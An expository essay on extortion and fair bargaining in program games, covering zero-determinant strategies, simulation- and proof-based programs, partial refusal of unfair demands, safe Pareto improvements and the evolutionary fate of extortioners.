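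All of this requires programs that can randomise. Two deterministic programs always produce one of the four outcomes in the payoff table. In the donation game, the only unequal outcomes give 3 to one player and −1 to the other. The player who gets −1 would do better to submit a program that always defects, which can't get less than 0. An equilibrium between deterministic programs must therefore give both players 2 or both players 0. The same argument applies with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because the player who gets 0 in an unequal outcome could secure at least 1 by always defecting.

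Player 1 can't solve this by randomising before he submits his program. Suppose he tosses a weighted coin, and with probability 0.6 he submits a program that copies its opponent. Otherwise he submits one that always defects. Player 2's program can tell which of the two it faces by reading the code. If it cooperates with the copying program and defects against the other, each player gets 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, or 1.2 on average. Player 2 gets more than the 0.8 that extortion would leave her, and player 1 no longer gets more than she does. For extortion to work, the program has to toss the coin while it runs, so that the opponent's program can't read the result.

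Cooper and colleagues describe how programs with no random source of their own can generate random numbers. Each player puts a random string of bits in their program's text, and the programs combine the two strings into a seed for a longer sequence. Neither player can control the result as long as the other chose a string at random. This helps players who want to coordinate, but it doesn't give player 1 a private toss. Player 2's program can read both strings, calculate the toss, and cooperate only when the extortion program is about to copy, so each player again gets 1.2.

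### Opponents that can tell when they are being simulated

The enforced ratio depends on the opponent cooperating as often in simulation as in real play. The standard model guarantees this because the opponent's program receives the same input in both cases. If its behaviour could differ, player 2 could gain at player 1's expense. For example, if the opponent always cooperated in simulation and always defected in real play, the extortion program would cooperate 60 per cent of the time, giving player 1 −0.6 and player 2 1.8. The fair program would do even worse against this opponent, getting −1 while the opponent got 3.

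To avoid this, the extortion program must pass its own exact text to the opponent. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld usually assumes that programs have access to their own code, but points out that this isn't necessary, since a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text (a quine).

Testing the opponent against some standard program would avoid the chain of simulations, but *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, shows why this approach fails. One of its programs runs the opponent against an unconditional cooperator and cooperates if the opponent does. An opponent can defeat this program by cooperating only when it faces a program that never looks at its opponent's code, and so defecting against the program that ran the test. The post's author concludes that an opponent can spot any test against a naive program, and that patching this particular trick won't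 help.

A program on a real computer may have access to more information than the standard model allows. It might check how much time is left, how much memory is in use or how many calls are already open, and any of these could show that another program is running it. The random numbers could also reveal this if the extortion program always supplied the same ones. Cooper and colleagues note a related problem with sequences generated from a finite string. Such a sequence has a maximum depth, and a program at that depth can't be inside a simulation, so it could safely defect. They expect the possible gain to shrink towards zero as the strings get longer.

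### Programs that run too long

The extortion program runs its opponent 60 per cent of the time, so an opponent that never finishes can keep it from finishing too. The effect on the payoffs depends on the rules. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld assumes that all programs finish or that the rules assign a default action, such as defection, to those that don't. If unfinished programs count as defecting, the ratio still holds, because the extortion program still cooperates with probability 0.6y, where y is now the probability that the opponent finishes and cooperates. If the rules instead disqualify slow programs, an opponent could run for almost the whole time allowed, so that any program that simulated it would exceed the limit.

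Honest opponents can also run out of time. The forum post describes a program that simulates its opponent for at most one second and defects if it has no answer by then. It would often time out against a fair program with a small ε. The extortion program is less likely to cause a timeout because its chains are short. If the opponent runs it once every time, the chain has a 0.6 per cent chance of going beyond ten calls to the extortion program, compared with 60 per cent for a fair program with ε = 0.05.

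The danger is greater when the opponent runs the extortion program more than once. There may be good reason to do so, since one cooperative result isn't enough to distinguish a program that cooperates 60 per cent of the time from one that always cooperates. Suppose the opponent runs the extortion program twice before acting. Each run calls the opponent again with probability 0.6, so one call to the opponent leads on average to 1.2 more. The probability h that the opponent finishes satisfies h = (0.4 + 0.6h)², and the relevant solution is 4/9, so with probability 5/9 the opponent never reaches a decision.

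### Shared random numbers

If both programs receive the same random sequence, the extortion program can fail to enforce the ratio when it uses the same numbers to make its own choice and to run the opponent. Suppose it defects when the first number is below 0.4 and otherwise runs the opponent on the same sequence and copies its move. Player 2 could then submit a program that cooperates only when the first number is at least 0.4. The extortion program runs this opponent only when the opponent will cooperate, so both programs cooperate 60 per cent of the time and get 1.2 each, which breaks the three-to-one ratio.

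The extortion program can restore the ratio by removing the first number before it runs the opponent, as Cooper and colleagues' programs do. The simulated opponent then bases its decision on the second number, so it cooperates in only 60 per cent of simulations. The extortion program cooperates with probability 0.36, and the payoffs are 1.44 and 0.48. A private toss would have the same effect.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this precaution isn't enough, because the formula for that game assumes that the two actions are independent. An opponent that could work out the extortion program's action in advance might cooperate half the time but never in the same play as the extortion program. Player 1 would then get 2.71 and player 2 would get 1.67, a ratio of gains of about 2.6. Player 2 would still do better by always cooperating, which would get her 1.91, but player 1 would no longer have fixed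 the relation between the payoffs. To fix it in this game, the extortion program needs random numbers that the opponent's program can't read.

### Programs that search for proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that decide by what they can prove about each other, without running each other. The basic version cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here P is the statement that both copies cooperate. If P is provable, each copy finds a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperates itself, which makes P true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by the theorem it can prove P, and both copies cooperate.

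An unlimited search for proofs may never end. Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the result still holds for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, if that limit is high enough. His theorem covers many pairs of differently written programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. The extortion program doesn't meet this condition, because it defects 40 per cent of the time even against an opponent that is certain to cooperate.

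The basic proof-based program therefore defects against the extortion program. To cooperate, it would need a proof that the extortion program cooperates, and a sound proof system can't prove this because it is false. Both players get 0, whereas a fair program would have reached mutual cooperation with the basic program.

Two variants that Oesterheld discusses in his 2022 note also defect against the extortion program. One looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This holds for the fair program, but the extortion program returns cooperation only 60 per cent of the time. The other, PrudentBot, requires a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and another that its opponent usually defects against a program that always defects. The second requirement is meant to exclude opponents that cooperate with everyone, though a fair program can also fail it if PrudentBot's threshold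 is too strict. The extortion program meets the second requirement, since it never cooperates with a defector, but fails the first.

A proof-based program could accept extortion if its author wrote it to cooperate with opponents that are not certain to cooperate. Suppose it cooperates when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with a probability of at least 0.6. Let P be the statement that the extortion program cooperates with it at that rate. If P is provable, the proof-based program cooperates, and the extortion program then cooperates with probability 0.6, so P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so the extortion program gets 2.4 and the proof-based program gets 0.8. If the author sets the threshold at 0.61, no such proof exists, and both players get 0.

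## From a payoff ratio to an explicit demand

From Press and Dyson's theorem, Y can work out how much he can earn against an extortioner, X, who keeps her strategy, but not whether she will keep it. Y has what Press and Dyson call a theory of mind if he believes that X has a strategy of her own and can change it in response to what he does. He then faces the same choice as the responder in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

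Press and Dyson's advice to each player depends on what that player believes about the other. If X thinks Y merely adjusts his play to raise his own payoff, she can stop watching him and collect her payoff. If she thinks he may be holding out on purpose, she should watch whether his cooperation fails to grow, and she may have to reduce χ, perhaps to 1. If she has stopped watching, "his resistance is futile", but he can't tell this from her moves, because she would play the same way if she were watching and waiting for him to give in.

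Visible code settles this question for the programs but not for the players who write them. Player 2's program can read the whole extortion program and find nothing in it that would ever lower χ, but by then player 2's program is fixed too. The players submit simultaneously, so player 2 must decide how her program will answer an unfair demand before she knows whether player 1 will make one. Either player may submit a program that makes such a demand or one that refuses it.

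### A treaty between informed players

Press was more hopeful about two players who both understand zero-determinant strategies. Each can fix the other's payoff, so they can agree to set both payoffs at the level for mutual cooperation. If one player's payoff drops, the other must have broken the agreement, and the injured player may lower the offender's payoff by the same amount for just as long. Press calls this a treaty in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), an exchange on the website Edge with the writer William Poundstone and others.

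In the donation game, X keeps the treaty by always cooperating after Y cooperates and cooperating two-thirds of the time after Y defects. Y then averages 2 whatever he does. The one-shot counterpart is the fair program with ε = 2/3, the value at which the opponent gets 2 whatever it does.

A single play has no later rounds in which to penalize defection. An opponent that always defects still gets 2, while the program that keeps the treaty gets −0.67. The programmer must therefore build the penalty into the code from the start, and a slightly smaller ε is enough. With ε = 0.65, the opponent gets 1.95 + 0.05y, so full cooperation is its best reply by a narrow margin. This program also does surprisingly well against extortion, as a calculation below shows.

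### Writing the demand as a condition

Nothing in the extortion program mentions a split. The three-to-one ratio follows from how often the program copies its opponent. Player 1 could instead write a conditional demand, which offers a stated level of cooperation if the opponent meets a stated condition:

```
Demand(opponent):
    if a proof exists that opponent(Demand) always cooperates:
        with probability 0.6, return Cooperate
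    return Defect
```

The two programs produce the same payoffs against an opponent that cooperates fully and against one that never does. In between they differ a great deal:

| Opponent cooperates with probability | Extortion program and opponent | Demand and opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4, 0.8 | 2.4, 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.16, 0.72 | 2.7, −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.2, 0.4 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

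Full cooperation is the best reply to both the extortion program and Demand. But Demand doesn't enforce a payoff ratio, and it punishes almost full cooperation more severely than outright refusal. If player 2's program cooperates 90 per cent of the time because of a bug or a cautious author, her payoff falls by 0.08 against the extortion program and by 1.7 against Demand.

Player 1 can't check Demand's condition by simulation, since an opponent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time will usually look fully cooperative in a single run. He can only make the test stricter. Suppose his program defects 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise runs the opponent n times and cooperates only if every run ends in cooperation. If the opponent cooperates with probability y, the program cooperates with probability 0.6yⁿ. The extortion program is the case where n is 1, and it cooperates 54 per cent of the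 time with an opponent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time. With ten runs, that falls to 21 per cent. As n grows, the program behaves more like Demand. A large n is dangerous against an opponent that also runs simulations, because the calls can multiply without end.

### Why equilibrium does not choose a split

Two more programs are enough to show what the authors are up against. Equal cooperates if it can prove that the opponent always cooperates with it. Yield cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it at least 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise, both defect. These are the basic proof-based program and its more lenient variant, and their payoffs against Demand and each other are as follows, with player 1's first:

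| | Player 2 submits Demand | Player 2 submits Equal | Player 2 submits Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits Demand** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.4, 0.8 |
| **Player 1 submits Equal** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 submits Yield** | 0.8, 2.4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Demand against Yield is a program equilibrium. Yield cooperates only with programs that cooperate at least 60 per cent of the time, so player 1 can get at most 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 with any program. Demand defects unless its opponent always cooperates, so player 2 can get at most 0.8. All of this stays true if the graded extortion program replaces Demand. If the players swap programs, the split is reversed and the pair is still an equilibrium. Equal against Equal is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to a program that cooperates less than fully gets at most 0.

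Without Equal, the table is a game of Chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm if the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. In the original donation game, defecting was better for player 1 whatever player 2 did, but here his best choice depends on what he expects player 2 to submit. If he expects either Demand or Yield, he should submit Demand when he thinks the chance of another Demand is below 1/3. Equal deters him more, because if he expects either Equal or Yield, he should submit Demand only when he thinks the chance of Equal is below 1/6.

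That is a reason to want a reputation for submitting Equal, but a weak reason to submit it. Once player 1 has submitted a program, player 2 does as well with Yield as with Equal if that program is Equal or Yield, and gets 0.8 instead of 0 if it is Demand. If both players see this and drop Equal, the remaining game is Chicken.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe the same difficulty for commitments in general. Folk theorems leave many efficient divisions open, and the players may have to agree on what would happen without an agreement before they can settle on one. In Chicken, each player might sincerely expect the other to give way, in which case no compromise looks like an improvement to both. Asking the players what they expect wouldn't help, because each gains by claiming to expect a favourable outcome.

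### Refusing some of the time

The best argument for refusal is that a program's willingness to accept bad offers affects which offers it gets. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) considered a four-round prisoner's dilemma between players who know each other's source code. Each player gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose your opponent offers to cooperate in only three rounds if you cooperate in all four, which would give you 9 points and your opponent 14. Accepting gets you 9 points instead of 8, but if your code accepts this offer, opponents who can read it will have no reason to make a better one.

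Yudkowsky didn't want to refuse every offer he considered unfair, because two players with slightly different ideas of fairness would then always end up with 8 each. He proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the opponent also does worse than under the fair one. If the opponent thinks it would be fair for Yudkowsky to get 11 and itself 13, he might settle for 10 for himself and 11 for the opponent. Both then get more than 8, but the opponent gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with him. A player could prepare a list of such bargains, each worse for both sides than the last, and look for one that also appears on the opponent's list.

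A reader of the post suggested doing this with probabilities. If the opponent insists on 13 for itself and 11 for the player, the player accepts 80 per cent of the time. The opponent's expected total is then 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as under the fair bargain. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page last updated in 2016, uses a similar rule but sets the acceptance rate slightly lower, so that the proposer expects slightly less from an unfair offer than from a fair one. If the fair split of $10 is $5 each, the responder accepts an offer of $4 with probability 83 per cent, which gives the proposer an expected $4.98 and the responder $3.32.

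The numbers are almost the same for our extortioner, who asks for 2.4 where 2 is fair, just as the proposer asks for $6 where $5 is fair. If player 2's program cooperates slightly less than 2/2.4 = 5/6 of the time, player 1 gets slightly less than 2 and would have done better to submit a fair program. Player 2 gets about 0.67, only about 0.13 less than if she gave in completely. She would lose 0.8 if she always refused.

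For any extortion factor χ, player 1 gets 8χ/(1 + 3χ) from full compliance, so player 2 has to cooperate less than (1 + 3χ)/(4χ) of the time. At χ = 5 that limit is 80 per cent, which leaves her 0.4. The limit never falls below 75 per cent, because player 1 can't get more than 2.67 however high χ is. But player 2 is left with about 2/χ, so a higher demand hurts her more even though she needs to refuse only slightly more often.

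The fair program with ε = 0.65 refuses at almost exactly this rate without examining the demand. Against the extortion program it cooperates with probability y = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.6y, which gives y = 0.82. The extortion program gets 1.97 and the fair program gets 0.66. With ε = 0.05 the fair program got only 0.09, so a program that cooperates outright more often loses much less by resisting extortion. However, it loses 0.65 against a program that always defects. Player 2 could limit this loss by having her program defect when it can prove that the opponent returns cooperation less than a third of the time, since any cooperation would then leave her below 0.

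Yudkowsky assumes that the players already have some idea of a fair division, which comes from a solution he calls "magical". The donation game is symmetric, so 2 each is the obvious candidate. In most games a fair division is harder to identify, because payoffs measured on two people's separate scales can't be compared directly. *Cooperative Oracles*, a post that formalises the proposal, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. If the sets differ, two honest players lose some of the gains from cooperation.

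Partial refusal may also fail to deter. It works only if making the demand is a worse choice than making a fair offer, given the extortioner's other opportunities. Yudkowsky gives the example of a seller who responds to an unfairly low price by selling the buyer only half as many paperclips. This doesn't deter a buyer who can go next door, get the same offer again and end up with all the paperclips for less. In a program game, an extortioner whose code will meet many opponents may not care much about one that refuses a sixth of the time.

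Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule in reply to the 2013 post: each player gets what the other considers that player's fair share. Suppose player 1 thinks it's fair for him to get 2.4 and player 2 to get 0.8, while player 2 thinks 2 each is fair. Then player 1 gets 2 instead of 2.4, and player 2 gets 0.8, the same as if she had yielded. But as another reader objected, player 2's idea of fairness now affects only player 1's payoff, so she could cut his share for no reason and lose nothing. The rule also works only if the player making the demand agrees to it. The extortion program keeps the gains at three to one, so if it gets 2, player 2 can get at most 0.67, not 0.8.

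### Which demands allow partial refusal

Player 2 can partly refuse the extortion program, because its cooperation falls in proportion to hers, but she can't partly refuse Demand. If her program cooperates 5/6 of the time against Demand, the proof fails and Demand always defects. Her refusal was supposed to discourage the demand, but it gives player 1 a payoff of 2.5, more than he asked for, and leaves her with −0.83.

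Player 2 can get around this by tossing the coin before she submits. With a probability slightly below 5/6 she submits a program that always cooperates with Demand, and otherwise she submits one that always defects. In the first case Demand's proof succeeds, so player 1 gets 2.4 and player 2 gets 0.8. In the second the proof fails and both get 0. On average player 1 gets slightly less than 2 and player 2 about 0.67, roughly what they get with the extortion program. An extortioner who tossed his own coin before submitting lost his advantage because the opponent's program could read the result, but player 2 wants her result to be readable because Demand's proof depends on it.

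Player 2 could also toss one coin inside her program if both programs receive the same random numbers and Demand evaluates its condition separately for each sequence. Player 1 decides whether Demand does this, and he might prefer to defect against any program that doesn't always cooperate, so that player 2 must either give in or refuse outright. Tossing the coin before submission works even then, because each of the two programs she might submit is deterministic.

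The right kind of refusal depends on the form of the demand, which she can't be sure of when she writes her program. A refusal with internal randomness is safe against a graded demand but does badly against an all-or-nothing one. The toss before submission gives about 2 and 0.67 against both, so it is the more robust choice.

### Submitting first

If player 1 submits first and player 2 reads his program before writing hers, she no longer has to guess what he will submit. Oesterheld explained to Filan that this is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other then chooses the best reply. Player 1 can even submit a program that runs player 2's program and copies its move, because player 2, having read it, will submit a program that cooperates rather than another copier.

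Extortion is much stronger in this setting. Player 2 can see that Demand is final and that cooperating brings her 0.8, while refusing brings 0. Player 1 could ask for more, up to nearly 2.67, and she would still do slightly better by accepting. If player 2 had moved first, she could have submitted Equal, which would limit him to 2, or Demand, which would leave him 0.8. So each player wants to be the first to submit a rigid program. If both rush to submit before either can see the other's program, they are back to submitting simultaneously and may both have submitted Demand.

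Yudkowsky thinks moving second should make no difference. On the standard view, which he calls causal decision theory, a responder offered $1 out of $10 should take it, because refusing only loses her the dollar. His alternative, logical decision theory, has an agent choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in a proposer's prediction of it. The responder's rule for low offers then affects which offers she receives, even after she has seen this one.

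He applies this to a robot whose code rejects every offer below $9. Giving the robot $9 would be the best reply to that code, but anyone who knew you would do so could build such a robot. He therefore recommends offering it $9 at most 55 per cent of the time, so that its designer gets slightly less than the fair $5 on average. He makes an exception for obstacles that nobody designed, such as a field that yields less grain than seems fair. Nobody is making a demand of the farmer, who would only go hungry by refusing to harvest it.

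Player 1's reason for submitting Demand matters to player 2. If he submitted it because he expected her to yield, a known policy of refusing would have changed his mind. If he never considered her response, she loses 0.13 by refusing partially or 0.8 by refusing outright, and gains nothing. He may also have tried to predict her policy and got it wrong, in which case her refusal comes too late to help either of them.

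Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived his rule from a formal decision theory. When both players reason this way, each would like to have committed first, and there is no obvious sense in which either did. A responder could just as well commit to rejecting anything below $9. He answers that neither side gains by claiming more than the other thinks fair, so a shared idea of fairness is a natural point of agreement, though this doesn't explain how the players come to share one.

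### When both sides make demands

Economists modelled incompatible commitments well before anyone built programs to make them. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 theory of disagreement in bargaining, two players try to commit to demands at the same time, unsure how much they would lose by backing down, and they deadlock if incompatible commitments both hold. In Tore Ellingsen's 1997 study of bargaining behaviour, players who insist on a fixed demand face players who adjust to their opponent's demand, much as Demand faces Yield.

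Programs that can read each other's code can still fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth nothing. Suppose each principal believes that the other has probably submitted a program that holds out for its own principal's favourite slot unless it faces a program that will never accept that slot. The best reply is a program that always picks your own favourite. Both principals submit such a program and get nothing, although each made the best choice given a reasonable but mistaken belief about the other.

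Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy in 2022 that they called a safe Pareto improvement. The players change their instructions so that everyone ends up at least as well off as they would have been under the original ones, however those would have turned out. The players therefore don't have to agree on what would have happened. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory. The two parties could instruct their delegates to hold a lottery instead, with each side's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war.

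In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the original players may give their delegates goals that differ from their own. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) notes that the delegates' payoffs typically have no direct connection to the preferences used to judge the result. An agreement is an improvement only if the original players prefer the outcome.

DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements into the programs themselves. Each renegotiating program contains a default program and a list of replacements for bad outcomes. When it is paired with another program of this kind, it computes what the two defaults would do against each other. If both lists give the same replacement for that outcome, the programs play the replacement. Otherwise, they play their defaults. In the meeting example, both lists could give slot 3 as the replacement for any failure to agree.

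DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player prefers some program that renegotiates to the same program without renegotiation. They mainly assume that opponents won't punish a program merely because it can renegotiate, and also that a player who is otherwise indifferent will choose to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each player also loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate up to the point where each gets the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. This guarantees both players at least that payoff. In the meeting example, this floor is 1 each, the value of slot 3.

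The guarantee adds nothing in the donation game. Among the efficient outcomes that leave nobody below 0, the most unequal give one player 2.67 and the other 0, so the floor is 0 each, which two Demand programs already get. If the programmers somehow agreed to consider no split more unequal than 2.4 and 0.8, the floor would rise to 0.8 each, and their programs could reach it by both cooperating 40 per cent of the time.

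Such a floor would also make demands more tempting. With a clash worth 0.8, Demand would do at least as well as Yield against every program in the table except Equal, so an author who expected either Demand or Yield would have no reason to yield. With a clash worth 0.4, Demand would do better than Yield if the chance of meeting another Demand were below 1/2, compared with 1/3 when a clash is worth nothing. Clashes would be less harmful but probably more frequent. The proof that players prefer to renegotiate doesn't rule this out, because it compares a program with a renegotiating version of itself and doesn't address how demanding that program should be.

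Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid changing the incentives by improving all the outcomes together. The players first play a "token game", whose moves have no effect of their own, and commit in advance to real actions that depend on its result. One example is a version of Chicken in which the players get −9 each if they clash, 5 and 1 if one gives way, and 3 each if both do. Player 2 also has a move that concedes the most to player 1 but is never worth choosing. By committing to use that move in some cases and to share the proceeds, the players can replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. A clash then gives each player −2 instead of −9, and if one gives way they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Every comparison between payoffs stays the same, so neither player has a reason to bargain differently.

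But this can't raise the payoffs when two Demand programs clash. The rule that replaces old payoffs with new ones has to be linear for each player, and it can't make anyone worse off. Nobody can improve on 2.4 and 0.8, or on the reverse, without hurting one of the players, so the rule must leave those payoffs unchanged. A linear rule that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, including the 0 for a clash. Payments between the players don't help, because 2 each already gives the highest possible total, and 2 lies between each player's best and worst payoffs. The players would need an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that in almost any game whose total payoff can vary, the players can benefit by selling an outsider a contract tied to the token game's result.

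### Taking an unfair share and making a threat

In everyday language, extortion means threatening to harm someone who doesn't pay. Press and Dyson's extortioner only withholds help. If the opponent refuses, both get the payoff for mutual defection, and if the opponent complies, both get more. Yudkowsky's example of a used car has the same structure. The car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. If the buyer refuses to pay more than $5,300, he is trying to keep $2,700 of the $3,000 gain, but the owner can turn him down and still have the car.

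Neither player can make a real threat in the donation game, because a player who defects never gets less than 0. A threat becomes possible if we add a third action, Harm, which lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and the opponent's by 3. Player 1 could then submit a program that defects if the opponent always cooperates and plays Harm otherwise. Player 2 gets −1 if her program always cooperates. If it defects instead, she gets −3 and player 1 gets −1. She does better by complying, but she would have done better still if player 1 had never submitted a program.

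Adding Harm also widens the range of equilibria. By the folk theorem, the lowest payoff a player can get in equilibrium falls from 0 to −3. Programs that punish any deviation with Harm can therefore keep a player's payoff below that of mutual defection.

Yudkowsky rules out giving in to such a threat. If bargaining fails, he says, a rational agent should do worse than in the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent does too, and here compliance would leave player 2 with −1 while player 1 gets 3. The probabilistic rule also allows much less compliance with threats. If player 2 complies with probability p, player 1's expected payoff is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. To make the threat worse for him than having no dealings with her, she must comply less than a quarter of the time, whereas she could accept the demand for 2.4 nearly 5/6 of the time. If mutual cooperation would otherwise have given him 2,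 the limit rises to three-quarters.

Refusing a threat is also riskier for player 2 than refusing an unfair share, because player 1's program may carry out the threat, whereas the worst result of refusing an unfair share is no deal. The two are harder to tell apart when the players have a history. If X and Y have each earned 2 a round for years and X switches to extortion, Y loses 2 a round by refusing, compared with what he is used to. He is still no worse off than if they had never dealt with each other, but he may well experience the demand as a threat.

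## Whether extortioners survive in evolving populations

When player 2 refuses an unfair demand, it is because she has thought about how player 1 will choose his program. Evolutionary models leave out this reasoning. In these models, members of a population meet in pairs, and strategies that earn higher average payoffs become more common, either because the players who use them have more offspring or because other players copy them. Biologists developed the approach for inherited behaviour, but it also suits software, since people often adopt a program because it has worked well for others.

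Even if extortion works on a single opponent who adapts, it may not spread through a population, because a strategy that spreads meets itself more and more often.

### Two extortioners

Suppose X and Y both extort with χ = 3 in the donation game. X's strategy makes s_X = 3s_Y, and Y's makes s_Y = 3s_X. Substituting the second equation into the first gives s_X = 9s_X, so both payoffs must be 0, the payoff for mutual defection. The same happens with any two extortion factors, because their product is greater than 1.

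Extortioners always defect after mutual defection, a property Akin calls being firm. Once two of them have both defected, neither ever cooperates again. If two reactive extortioners both open with cooperation, each cooperates with probability 0.6 in round two, 0.36 in round three and so on, for an average of 2.5 cooperative moves each. Each player's expected total payoff is therefore 5, however long the match lasts, which averages 0.005 per round over 1,000 rounds.

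When two extortion programs play each other, both get exactly 0. Each runs the other, creating a chain of runs that ends when one program defects outright. Every program above it in the chain then copies that defection.

### Winning matches and dying out

The biologist John Maynard Smith defined a test for whether a strategy can persist in a population. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against it. If a rival strategy earns the same amount, the first strategy must earn more against the rival than the rival earns against itself.

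Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, applied this test to extortion. Extortioners earn only the mutual-defection payoff against each other, while a cooperator earns more than that against them. Extortion therefore fails the test for every finite χ. In the donation game with χ = 3, for example, a lone cooperator in a large population of extortioners averages 0.8, while the extortioners average almost nothing.

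Most of Adami and Hintze's numerical work is about an equalizer. Their example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperates with probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 and gives every opponent an average of 2. It outscores win-stay, lose-shift in every match, averaging 2.45. But win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each when they meet each other, and equalizers earn only 2. In the replicator equations, which make a strategy's share grow when its payoff is above the population's average, win-stay, lose-shift drove the equalizer to extinction from every starting mixture they tried.

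The equations assume an infinite population and endless matches, so Adami and Hintze also simulated 1,024 players, each playing eight others chosen at random for an average of about 500 rounds per opponent. The equalizer's share of the population again fell, whether it began at 40 or 60 per cent.

They then let the strategies mutate, giving each of a player's probabilities a 1 per cent chance of changing to a random value when the player reproduced. The whole population began as equalizers, but after about 500 generations it had evolved into a generous cooperator, which cooperates almost half the time even after mutual defection. Without mutation, the equalizer narrowly beats that cooperator, 2.125 to 2.11. The four probabilities of a zero-determinant strategy have to satisfy an equation, so most of its mutants no longer enforce a relation between the two players' payoffs.

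Extortioners should be just as fragile as equalizers. Hilbe and colleagues show that each type forms a two-dimensional set within the four-dimensional space of memory-one strategies, so a random change to a strategy in either set nearly always moves it out of that set.

### Small populations

Extortioners do better when the population is tiny. Suppose one newcomer joins a group of extortioners, making M players in all, and everyone plays everyone else. If the newcomer earns s in each match, its total is (M − 1)s. Each extortioner gets χs from the newcomer and nothing from the other extortioners. The newcomer is therefore ahead only if M − 1 is greater than χ. At χ = 3, an unconditional cooperator among three extortioners earns 2.4 in total, the same as each of them. With a fourth extortioner, the cooperator earns 3.2 and each extortioner still earns 2.4.

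Hilbe and colleagues found the same limit for win-stay, lose-shift, which always earns more than extortioners if the population has more than 1 + χ members. They also simulated populations in which mutants could have any memory-one strategy, and measured how much time the population spent close to extortion strategies. With their parameter values, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten players. Larger populations came to play strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift, and their average payoffs rose.

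Even in large populations, extortioners can help win-stay, lose-shift players replace defectors. A win-stay, lose-shift player alternates between cooperation and defection against someone who always defects, losing an average of 0.5 a round in the donation game, so a few such players can't spread among defectors. Extortioners can spread there by chance, because extortioners and defectors get 0 against each other and against their own type. Once extortioners are common, win-stay, lose-shift can spread because it averages 0.31 a round against the reactive extortioner with χ = 3, while extortioners get 0 from each other. As it spreads, its players get 2 from each other, and extortioners get only 0.92 from them.

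In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, populations limited to permanent defection and win-stay, lose-shift mostly defected. Adding either extortioners or tit-for-tat shifted large populations towards win-stay, lose-shift, although extortioners were never the most common strategy. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes a similar transition as part of a cycle. Extortioners help a large population move from selfish strategies to compliant ones, which never earn more than their opponents. Other strategies can then undermine compliance.

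### Opponents who adapt without copying

Extortion works against an opponent who responds to it by cooperating. When it succeeds in a single population, other players copy it until the extortioners have no one left to extort.

Hilbe and colleagues therefore also studied two separate populations, using Damore and Gore's earlier model of hosts and the symbionts that live inside them. Hosts play only against symbionts, so a successful extortioner never meets its own kind. But a host whose symbionts always cooperate can gain by ceasing to cooperate altogether, which raises its payoff from 2.4 to 3 when b = 3 and c = 1.

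Each host plays against its own group of symbionts. If those symbionts evolve quickly, the temptation to defect is harmless, because a host that always defects soon has symbionts that do the same, and gets 0, while a host that keeps extorting has symbionts that cooperate. When both species evolved at the same speed, neither extorted the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first, but in the long run the hosts became extortioners and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. Biologists call this advantage of the slower-evolving species the Red King effect.

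The model fits program games well when the two roles belong to different groups, such as buyers and sellers. If sellers revise their programs every week and buyers rarely do, the buyers' programs can extort and the sellers' programs will adapt. But the model assumes that sellers pursue only their own immediate gain.

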